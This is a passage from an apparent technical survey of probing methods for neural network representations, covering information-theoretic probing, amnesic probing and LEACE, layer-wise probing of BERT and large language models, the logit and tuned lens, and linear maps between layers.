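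They also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and more precise weights take more bits. It gave similar results. Training with this code also prunes units that save fewer bits than they take to send. In the probe of the embedding layer, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the control tags.

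Code length still depends on choices about the probe as well as on the layer. The online code's length varies with the type of probe and how it is trained, and the variational code's length varies with the prior, the assumption made before training about which probe weights are likely.

### Untrained networks as baselines

Comparison with an untrained network, as in Alain and Bengio's first experiment, also helps to put a probe's accuracy in context. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's trained word embeddings into an untrained recurrent layer. A linear probe on this layer tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as well as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%). Selectivity differed far more, at 20.6 on the untrained layer and 31.4 on the trained one. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training had taught the second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

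Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random orthonormal matrices and probed for seven linguistic properties. For parts of speech, in a larger dataset than before, accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. The code lengths were 462, 294 and 192 kilobits, respectively. Even random weights mix neighbouring words into each vector, which helps a probe predict how a word is used.

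### Usable information

Code length puts a number on effort, and usable information puts a number on what a limited predictor can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set 𝒱 of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every label y. The lowest average loss that a permitted predictor can reach is

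$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

H_𝒱(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't get to see x. The usable information, also called 𝒱-information, is the reduction in loss from seeing it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The set 𝒱 must include predictors that ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

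In the earlier product example, the label was x₁x₂ and each input was +1 or −1. Without the inputs, the best loss is 1 bit. The best linear probe on the inputs also has a loss of ln 2 nats, or 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0. The classes are linearly separable on the hidden layer, so a linear probe there can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the usable information is 1 bit. The inputs and the hidden layer both have 1 bit of mutual information with the label.

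Processing can increase usable information only because the set of predictors 𝒱 is restricted. Let t be the processing step and f a probe that works well on t(X). Applying t and then f also predicts the label from X. If 𝒱 contains this combined predictor, X is at least as informative as t(X), and the data processing inequality holds. But a ReLU layer followed by a linear probe is not itself a linear probe, so the ReLU layer can make information usable to linear probes that was not usable before. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message, which adds no information but makes the content readable.

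A probe's held-out loss estimates H_𝒱(Y | X), so usable information formalizes what ordinary probing already measures. Xu and colleagues also prove that, for suitably simple predictors, the estimation error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Mutual information, by contrast, is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors.

*Conditional probing* (2021) extends the definition to measure what a layer adds to a baseline, such as the word embeddings. It compares a probe on the baseline alone with a probe on the baseline and the layer together. Simply subtracting the baseline's usable information from the layer's can miss what the layer adds. Suppose the baseline supplies half a bit about the label, and a later layer supplies a different half bit but has lost the first. The difference is zero, but comparing the two probes still measures the half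 bit that the later layer adds.

### How large should a probe be?

Usable information depends on the permitted probes, which raises the question of how powerful they should be. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the best probe available. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a linguistic property T. Any probe q gives a lower bound:

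$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property without the representation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. The gap between the two sides of the bound equals the probe's excess loss over a perfect predictor. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation containing the answer.

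The authors also object to control tasks. Giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity of a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The ideal probe for the control task is a lookup table, and selectivity penalises probes that memorise well, even though part of knowing a language is having memorised its words.

They accept an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about a language model such as BERT. The model almost certainly gives different sentences different representations, so one could in principle recover each sentence from its representation. The representation therefore contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

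Real probes can miss information that a representation contains. In an experiment on eleven languages, the authors trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five languages. In Turkish it appeared to provide less, by 4.2% of the total uncertainty, although the true amount cannot be lower. The authors attribute such results to limited training data and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

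Advocates of simple probes want to measure how easily information can be extracted from a layer. Alain and Bengio used linear probes because a classifier's last layer must make the classes easy for a linear rule to separate. A powerful probe needs more training data (*On the data requirements of probing*, 2022), and it can compute things that the network has not. For example, Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones, an error that their linear probe made less often. They suspect that the larger probe combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" that the layer itself had not combined. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer errors overall, so the simpler one is more likely to misrepresent what the layer encodes.

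Random labels may not isolate the probe's contribution either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt, because the same linear probe scored 71.2% when predicting control labels from ELMo's first layer but 65.2% from its second.

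Counting only very simple probes also leads to an absurd result. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) found that the best representation is then a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position assigned to the word and 0 everywhere else. A probe can often label a word's part of speech just by identifying the word, because most words are usually used as one part of speech, and no representation makes a word easier to identify than a one-hot vector. The paper proposes plotting accuracy against complexity and keeping each probe that no other probe beats on both. It also recommends harder tasks. When probes had to work out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT's advantage over representations without context became large.

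In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) revise the case for large probes that they had earlier helped make. They write that the earlier analysis described unlimited data, in which case nobody would need a pretrained network. They instead measure how much information a probe can extract after training on a given number of examples. With very little data, a probe can overfit BERT's long vectors and predict worse than it would with no representation. As the amount of data grows without limit, the measure approaches the usable information for that type of probe.

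The two positions therefore suit different questions. To find out whether a layer has lost some information, a researcher should use the strongest probe available, because a weak probe can fail even when the information is present. A limited probe is needed to find out what the network has made easy for later layers to extract, and it helps to report results for probes of several sizes.

### Decodable is not the same as used

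None of these measures shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained two networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help it, and the other on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then probed both for tense. Accuracy was 82.8% for the past-tense network and 82.9% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

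Most of this information came from the word embeddings, which were pretrained in both networks. In a comparison on the full training set, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the embeddings started from random values. A probe's accuracy on a network with pretrained parts may therefore reflect the earlier training more than the training under study.

To test for use directly, researchers can remove the property and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's final representations:

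1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered representations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Removing any directions could harm BERT's predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for words that BERT could see in its input. Before any removal, BERT predicted these words with about 94% accuracy.

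| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information from the network's representations didn't reduce its word-prediction accuracy. Removing the broad part of speech reduced it by 32 points. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal.

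The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence. The procedure removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional representation, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for both dependency labels and detailed parts of speech, so those two results provided no evidence that BERT uses either property.

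They then tried more precise methods, including one introduced in *LEACE* (2023). It relies on the fact that a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess only if the classes have different average activations. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, and a formula gives the solution directly. If the labels are known at the time of removal, it moves each class's average to the overall average. Word prediction fell from 94.1% to 86.8% without dependency labels, 71.0% without detailed parts of speech and 90.2% without broad ones. Removing the same number of random directions always left it above 93.7%. BERT's word prediction seems to depend on all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. Removing dependency labels lowered it by 7 points, compared with 87 originally.

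Even LEACE removes only what a linear probe can find, as measured by the probe's average loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank members of one class above members of the other after the two classes' averages have become equal. A property may also remain decodable within each category of the main task. For example, if men score higher than women on some direction among doctors but lower among nurses, the overall averages can match while gender remains easy to decode within each profession.

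Later layers may also rebuild a property removed from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part of speech from BERT's first seven layers, one layer at a time. Linear probes on later layers could still predict it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The earlier layer must still have contained the information in a form that linear probes could not use.

### When the probe learns the wrong feature

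Removal and detection both depend on the probe having found the intended property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a linear probe may rely partly on a correlated feature even when the property's own feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. An unregularised linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

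For example, suppose a layer has two units. The first represents the property, with a sign that always equals the label, and the second represents something else.

| Activations | Label | Distance from boundary, first unit only | Distance from boundary, sum of both units | Activations after removing the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1) | +1 | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |
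| (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |

A probe that uses only the first unit classifies every example correctly, with a margin of 1. The second unit agrees with the label on the two hardest examples, so adding it raises the margin to 1.41, the most any linear probe can achieve. Training therefore leads to a probe that weights both units equally.

Removing that probe's direction erases the second unit's value in the first and third rows, although that unit had nothing to do with the property. The property can still be decoded in the other two rows. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a drop in performance after such a removal does not prove that the network was using the property. In their experiments on four datasets, repeated removal destroyed more of the main task's features as the correlation between task and property grew, until the classifier was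 guessing at random. Averaging can help. It would pick the right direction in this example because the two classes' average activations, (2, 0) and (−2, 0), differ only in the first unit. If the second unit were also higher on average for one class, averaging would pick a wrong direction too.

The same mechanism can make a probe fail when the data changes. The input (1, −3) has a positive first unit, so its label should be +1, but the trained probe adds the units, gets −2 and predicts −1. The original data would not have revealed the problem, since the probe classified every example in it correctly. Uselis and Oh's Waterbirds probes failed in a similar way when they relied on the background instead of the bird.

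## Probing the layers of language models

A probe takes one vector per input, but each layer of a transformer language model computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A text of 20 tokens gives 640 vectors in a model with 32 layers. Researchers looking for the layer that best represents a property must therefore also choose which token to probe or how to combine the tokens' vectors.

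### One vector per token

A token's residual stream starts as an embedding, which doesn't depend on the surrounding words, and each layer ℓ adds an update to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell$$

The update F_ℓ depends on the token's own vector and, through a step called attention, on the vectors of other tokens. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the information it contributes tends to stay decodable until later updates cancel or obscure it.

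By the data processing inequality, all of a layer's vectors together can't contain more information about the text than the previous layer's vectors. But attention can add information from other tokens to a single token's vector. A probe on one token may therefore improve with depth because the vector contains more information, and not only because the information has become easier to decode.

In BERT, attention works in both directions, so any token's vector can contain information about the whole sentence. In models that predict the next token, such as Llama, attention reaches only earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. Researchers usually probe that last vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors to study a property of a text, and they probe a word's own vector to study a property of that word.

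### Edge probing of BERT

Older language software often analysed parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then meaning. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the same order in the layers of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another.

The study used edge probing, which puts every task into the same form. The probe receives the vectors of one or two spans of words and labels the span or the relation between the two. For "the dog chased the ball", it might receive the vectors for "dog" and "chased" and have to answer "subject". It receives no vectors from outside the spans, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from BERT's processing. The eight tasks ranged from labeling parts of speech to coreference, which means deciding whether two expressions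 refer to the same thing.

To locate each task in depth, they let the probe combine all the layers:

$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h^{(\ell)}$$

Layer 0 is the embedding. The weights s_ℓ are positive and sum to 1, and they are trained together with the probe and the overall scale γ. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ.

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

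$$\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

Suppose a probe scores 80 on the embeddings alone, then 88, 90, 90 and 92 as four layers are added one at a time. The improvements are 8, 2, 0 and 2, so the expected layer is (8 + 4 + 0 + 8)/12, or about 1.7.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The weights for the grammatical tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while those for the more semantic tasks were spread across the network. The order and relative depths were similar in the 12-layer version.

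The order held on average but not in every sentence. In one that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled "toronto" as a place. After labelling it as the thing that was "smoked", they relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, so the semantic role came before the simpler decision about the type of name.

### Challenges to the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested how well these measures match the traditional order. The expected layer correlated very strongly with that order (0.933). The centre of gravity correlated only weakly (0.319), and with eight tasks a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

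Niu and colleagues also argue that the expected layer is hard to interpret when no single layer solves the task. If a task's score improves equally at each of 24 layers, its expected layer is 12.5, although nothing special happens there. Improvement on the most semantic tasks is spread across layers in this way, so these tasks get high values without belonging to the higher layers. The largest improvement came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in the first layer for six of them. They conclude that the results fit another account equally well, in which BERT's layers represent grammar and meaning in parallel, with meaning spread more evenly.

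Niu and colleagues had similar doubts about a 2019 study by Jawahar and colleagues, which placed surface features in BERT's lower layers, grammar in the middle and meaning at the top. All three of the study's grammatical tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9 of 12, but so did four of its five semantic tasks. Accuracies also differed little between layers. For verb tense, layers 6 and 11 differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Niu and colleagues then built a probe that weights layers and tokens separately for each sentence. This probe gave more weight to lower layers for surface features such as sentence length, but its layer weights did not separate grammar from meaning. The layer with the most weight also varied with the sentence and with the probe's random starting weights.

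Part of the early disagreement may come from the choice of measure. According to the survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), another group found that parts of speech were easiest to decode from BERT's middle layers, not its early ones. Tenney and colleagues could already tag 89% of words correctly from the embeddings. A measure that adds layers one at a time therefore places the task early, even if a single-layer probe does best on a higher layer.

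The order also depends on the model and the word. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found that ELECTRA, a relative of BERT with a different training objective, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers. *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction* (Aoyama and Schneider, 2022) used BERT's layers to predict missing words without a probe. It reproduced the general pattern, but the layers that encoded grammar and meaning differed between categories of words. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that large language models encode grammar before meaning, though its own geometric methods only partly confirm this.

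Other properties follow no such order. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in up to six languages. They tested for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes identified the inflection with 90–100% accuracy at almost every layer. For the dictionary form, their accuracy was 80–100% in the first layers and then declined, most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-Large, from about 90% to 30%. Accuracy declined less for probes with a hidden layer, so the later layers still contained some of the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

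### Decoding the model's own prediction

A model that predicts the next token has to turn its last vector into a prediction about that token, whatever the current token is. Researchers can trace how this prediction forms by checking what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. This requires no labels, because the target is the model's own output.

The model computes its output by normalising the final vector and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The final vector is a middle layer's vector plus all the later updates, so the scores are

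$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k\Big] W_U$$

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out the later updates:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

It has nothing to train. For GPT-2, its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer, but it works badly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. It also favours some tokens systematically. To measure this, they averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's own averages, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

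$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions match, and it was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens gives a typical token about a sixteenth of the probability that the model does. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia's 160-million and 12-billion-parameter models differed by only 0.0068 bits.

A small example shows two reasons why the logit lens and the model can make different predictions. Suppose there is no normalisation and the residual stream has two units, which after the last layer are the scores for "cat" and "dog". If the later layers add (0, 3) to every vector, then (2, 0) becomes (2, 3) and the model predicts "dog", but the logit lens predicts "cat" from (2, 0). Adding (0, 3) before applying the logit lens corrects this. If the later layers instead swap the two units, no constant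 works for every input, but a matrix that swaps them does.

The tuned lens makes both kinds of correction. It gives each layer a translator, which consists of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

With the network frozen, Belrose and colleagues trained each translator to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution p to the lens's distribution q_ℓ:

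$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

The translators start out as the logit lens, with A_ℓ set to the identity matrix, and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The tuned lens keeps the model's own W_U because training a new one for each layer took many more steps and often gave worse predictions.

The tuned lens had a much smaller bias than the logit lens, and its perplexity was lower at every layer of the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens's perplexity falls smoothly with depth towards that of the final output, so the prediction forms gradually across the layers.

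Early predictions call for some caution because the translator is itself a trained model. Its constant b_ℓ alone could encode which tokens are common, without using any information from the layer. To test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched a layer of Pythia 410M for the directions that most affected the lens's output. They then replaced the activations along each direction with their average and ran the rest of the model. Directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). This is better evidence that the model uses those features than a probe's accuracy would be.

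A model's prediction settles at different layers for different inputs. Belrose and colleagues counted how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top prediction stopped changing. On all 11 tasks they compared, inputs that the model had taken longer to learn in training also tended to need more layers.

An early layer of a language model can give more accurate predictions than the last layer. In one experiment, three models received prompts containing examples with wrong answers. Predictions decoded from their layers with the tuned lens were most accurate at an early layer and no better than guessing at the last.

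### Middle layers compared with the last

For tasks other than predicting the next token, a middle layer often gives better results than the last one. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of models including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used 32 English tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer beat the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Only ten of the tasks involve training a classifier to sort single texts. Others, such as clustering, depend on the distances between vectors, so the result reflects the geometry of a layer's vectors as well as what a probe can decode from them.

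Skean and colleagues attribute the middle layers' advantage to training on next-token prediction. In Pythia, the token vectors of a text spread over fewer directions in the middle layers than in earlier or later ones. They interpret this as the model discarding noise while keeping useful features. BERT, which isn't trained to predict the next token, showed no strong drop in the middle layers. But its middle layers also outperformed its last layer, so next-token training can't be the whole explanation.

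Odonnat and colleagues ran a larger test on newer language models, along with their study of vision transformers. They trained over 54,000 linear probes on nine models, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages and averaging each text's token vectors. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The second normalisation layer rescales the residual stream between a block's attention and feed-forward steps.

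| Model | Residual stream, last layer | Residual stream, 60% depth | Second normalisation layer, 60% depth | Best place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
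| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Moving the probe from the last layer to 60% depth changed accuracy by −1.1 to +1.3 points when it stayed on the residual stream, but by +2.0 to +3.5 points when it also moved to the normalisation layer. Much of the gain therefore came from the probe's position within the block, possibly because normalising the vectors before averaging them prevents a few very long ones from dominating the average.

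Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% depth after seeing the test results, so it would probably do slightly worse on new models. Even on the models they tested, it was no better than the last layer in 22% of the model-task combinations. The best depth was around 70% for the Qwen3 models and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Studies of single properties find the best layer at similar depths. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect truth from the last token at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, using 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using that layer instead of the last one lowered the probe's error by 0.084 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), but by only 0.018 in the largest (72 billion). By contrast, the gains Odonnat and colleagues found from the normalisation layer generally grew with model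 size. The two studies differ in task, token and place within the block, so it isn't clear whether the last layer's disadvantage shrinks in larger models.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), probes that predict whether a maths problem can be solved were most accurate at layer 16 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 18 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In later layers, accuracy typically levelled off or fell slightly.

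The last layer is sometimes the better one to probe. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model needs an external tool to answer a question. It compared the middle and last layers of six models by AUROC. The last layer was better in Qwen3-1.7B (0.863 against 0.835) and Qwen3-14B (0.929 against 0.920), and the middle layer was better in the other four, by 0.004 to 0.023. In every model, a probe on all the layers at once scored 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the two. That probe has many more weights, but the gain on test data suggests that a linear probe can't get all the useful information from any one of these layers.

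### Locating a property in one layer

These results make it hard to assign a property to one layer. The best layer differs between properties, such as dictionary form and inflection, and between models, such as Qwen3 and Llama 3. It can differ much less between datasets. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) stresses that no single layer is best for all of its question-answering datasets, but the peaks for three of them lie within about two layers of each other.

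The best layer to probe can also depend on the token. *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* reports that BERT tends to encode verb tense and noun number in the separate token for a final "s". A probe on a different token might find this information only after attention has moved it there, or not at all. The same study found that most information about word position fades with depth, but the tokens at the end of a sentence carry some of it to higher layers.

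Models differ in how much they rely on punctuation tokens. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) intervened on these tokens to test whether models need them. The tokens were both necessary and sufficient to preserve GPT-2's performance in several layers, but the results differed starkly for DeepSeek and Gemma. Always probing the full stop at the end of a text could therefore suit one model better than another.

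Even with the token fixed, accuracy often has no clear peak. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would trigger an unusual mode of response. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The highest value was 0.866, but that is little reason to locate the property at that layer, since 40 layers do almost as well. One would expect a plateau like this if some layers add the information to the residual stream and later layers leave it there.

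Some of the information also came from the prompts. The same kind of probe reached an accuracy of 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced these responses, probably because the prompts that led the larger model to produce them were more ambiguous. Only accuracy above 0.72 could reflect something specific to the larger model.

Kunz and Kuhlmann, in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, propose measuring each layer's gain over the previous one instead of looking for the highest score. If probes on five successive layers score 60%, 80%, 81%, 82% and 81%, the fourth layer is the best one for building a classifier that decodes the property. But most of the improvement happens at the second layer, which helps identify which part of the network makes the property decodable.

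## Predicting one layer's activations from another's

A probe needs labels, and its accuracy concerns only the property those labels describe. An auxiliary model can instead predict the activations of a second layer, in the same network or a different one, without labels.

Suppose A and B are the activation matrices of two layers over the same n inputs, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The auxiliary model is a matrix M, and AM is its prediction of B. A good M makes the squared error small, added up over all inputs and units:

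$$\|AM - B\|_F^2$$

Dividing the error by the total variance of B turns it into a score, the explained variance:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|AM - B\|_F^2}{\|B\|_F^2}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a map that does no better than predicting each unit's average. It can be negative on new inputs. If the columns aren't shifted to mean zero, the score can be misleadingly high. For example, if a unit's activations are 10, 11 and 12, always predicting 11 explains none of the variance, but the formula would give 0.99 without the shift.

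### Five kinds of map

Restricting M determines which differences between the layers count as errors. The table lists the usual choices, roughly in order of freedom.

| Map | Permitted M | How to find the best M |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Pairs each unit of A with one unit of B | Exact matching algorithm |
| Sparse linear | Mostly zero weights | Iterative training |
| Orthogonal (Procrustes) | Rotations and reflections | Formula |
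| Limited rank | Passes on at most k directions | Formula |
| Unrestricted linear | Any matrix | Formula |

For one-to-one matching, researchers usually correlate every unit of one layer with every unit of the other and choose the pairing with the highest total correlation. If the layers differ in width, some units have no partner. *Soft matching*, one of the methods in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), solves this by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners.

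A sparse map predicts each unit of B from a few units of A. The LASSO objective achieves this by adding a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

$$\min_M \; \|AM - B\|_F^2 + \alpha \sum_{i,j} |m_{ij}|$$

A larger α sets more weights to exactly zero. This problem has no general formula for its solution, so the map needs iterative training.

The other three maps have closed-form solutions, which Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, set out together. The best unrestricted map is

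$$M = A^{+}B$$

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, equal to (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ if no column of A is a combination of the others. The orthogonal and limited-rank maps use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as USVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length one, and S is diagonal and contains the amount of stretching in each direction. For the best orthogonal map, decompose AᵀB and leave out the stretching:

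$$A^\top B = USV^\top, \qquad M = UV^\top$$

The best map of rank k comes instead from the singular value decomposition of the unrestricted prediction AA⁺B. If the columns of V_k are its first k right singular vectors, the map is M = A⁺B V_k V_kᵀ, which keeps the k directions in which the prediction varies most.

A small example shows how these maps differ. Let u and v be uncorrelated signals with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the source layer be (u, v). The table gives the explained variance for three target layers.

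| Target layer | One-to-one | Orthogonal | Rank 1 | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (v, u) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| ((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2) | 41% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| (u, 3v) | 60% | 60% | 90% | 100% |

For the last target, AᵀB is diagonal with entries n and 3n, so U and V only reorder the axes and M is the identity matrix. An orthogonal map can't triple v. The rank-1 map does better here by reproducing 3v and ignoring u, so neither constraint, limited rank or orthogonality, is strictly looser than the other. Correlation ignores scale, so one-to-one matching scored by correlation would look perfect on this target.

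The unrestricted map overfits most easily. Like a linear probe, it can fit even random targets if the source layer is wide enough, so the score should come from held-out inputs. Ridge regression reduces overfitting by penalising the squared weights, and it still has a closed-form solution, M = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀB.

### Explained variance has a direction

Suppose one layer's activations are (u, v), where u and v are independent with mean zero and equal variance, and another layer's are (u). A linear map predicts (u) from (u, v) perfectly, with weights of 1 and 0. In the other direction, the best prediction of (u, v) is (u, 0), which misses v and therefore half of the variance, so R² is 0.5. A high score in one direction shows that the source contains what varies in the target, but the source may contain much more.

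The same asymmetry appears in the linear networks of *Not all solutions are created equal*. Some of their hidden layers are task-specific, meaning the task determines their geometry, and others are task-agnostic. Among networks that computed the same function, predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one gave the lowest scores. Averaging over directions of prediction hides such differences. *SharedSAE* (2026), for example, translates activations between language models and reports a mean over all ordered pairs of models.

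Scale also matters only in the target layer. The layer (u, 0.01v) predicts (u, v) perfectly, because M can multiply the second unit by 100. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) points out that CKA, by contrast, gives less weight to low-variance directions in the source.

### The first mapping layers

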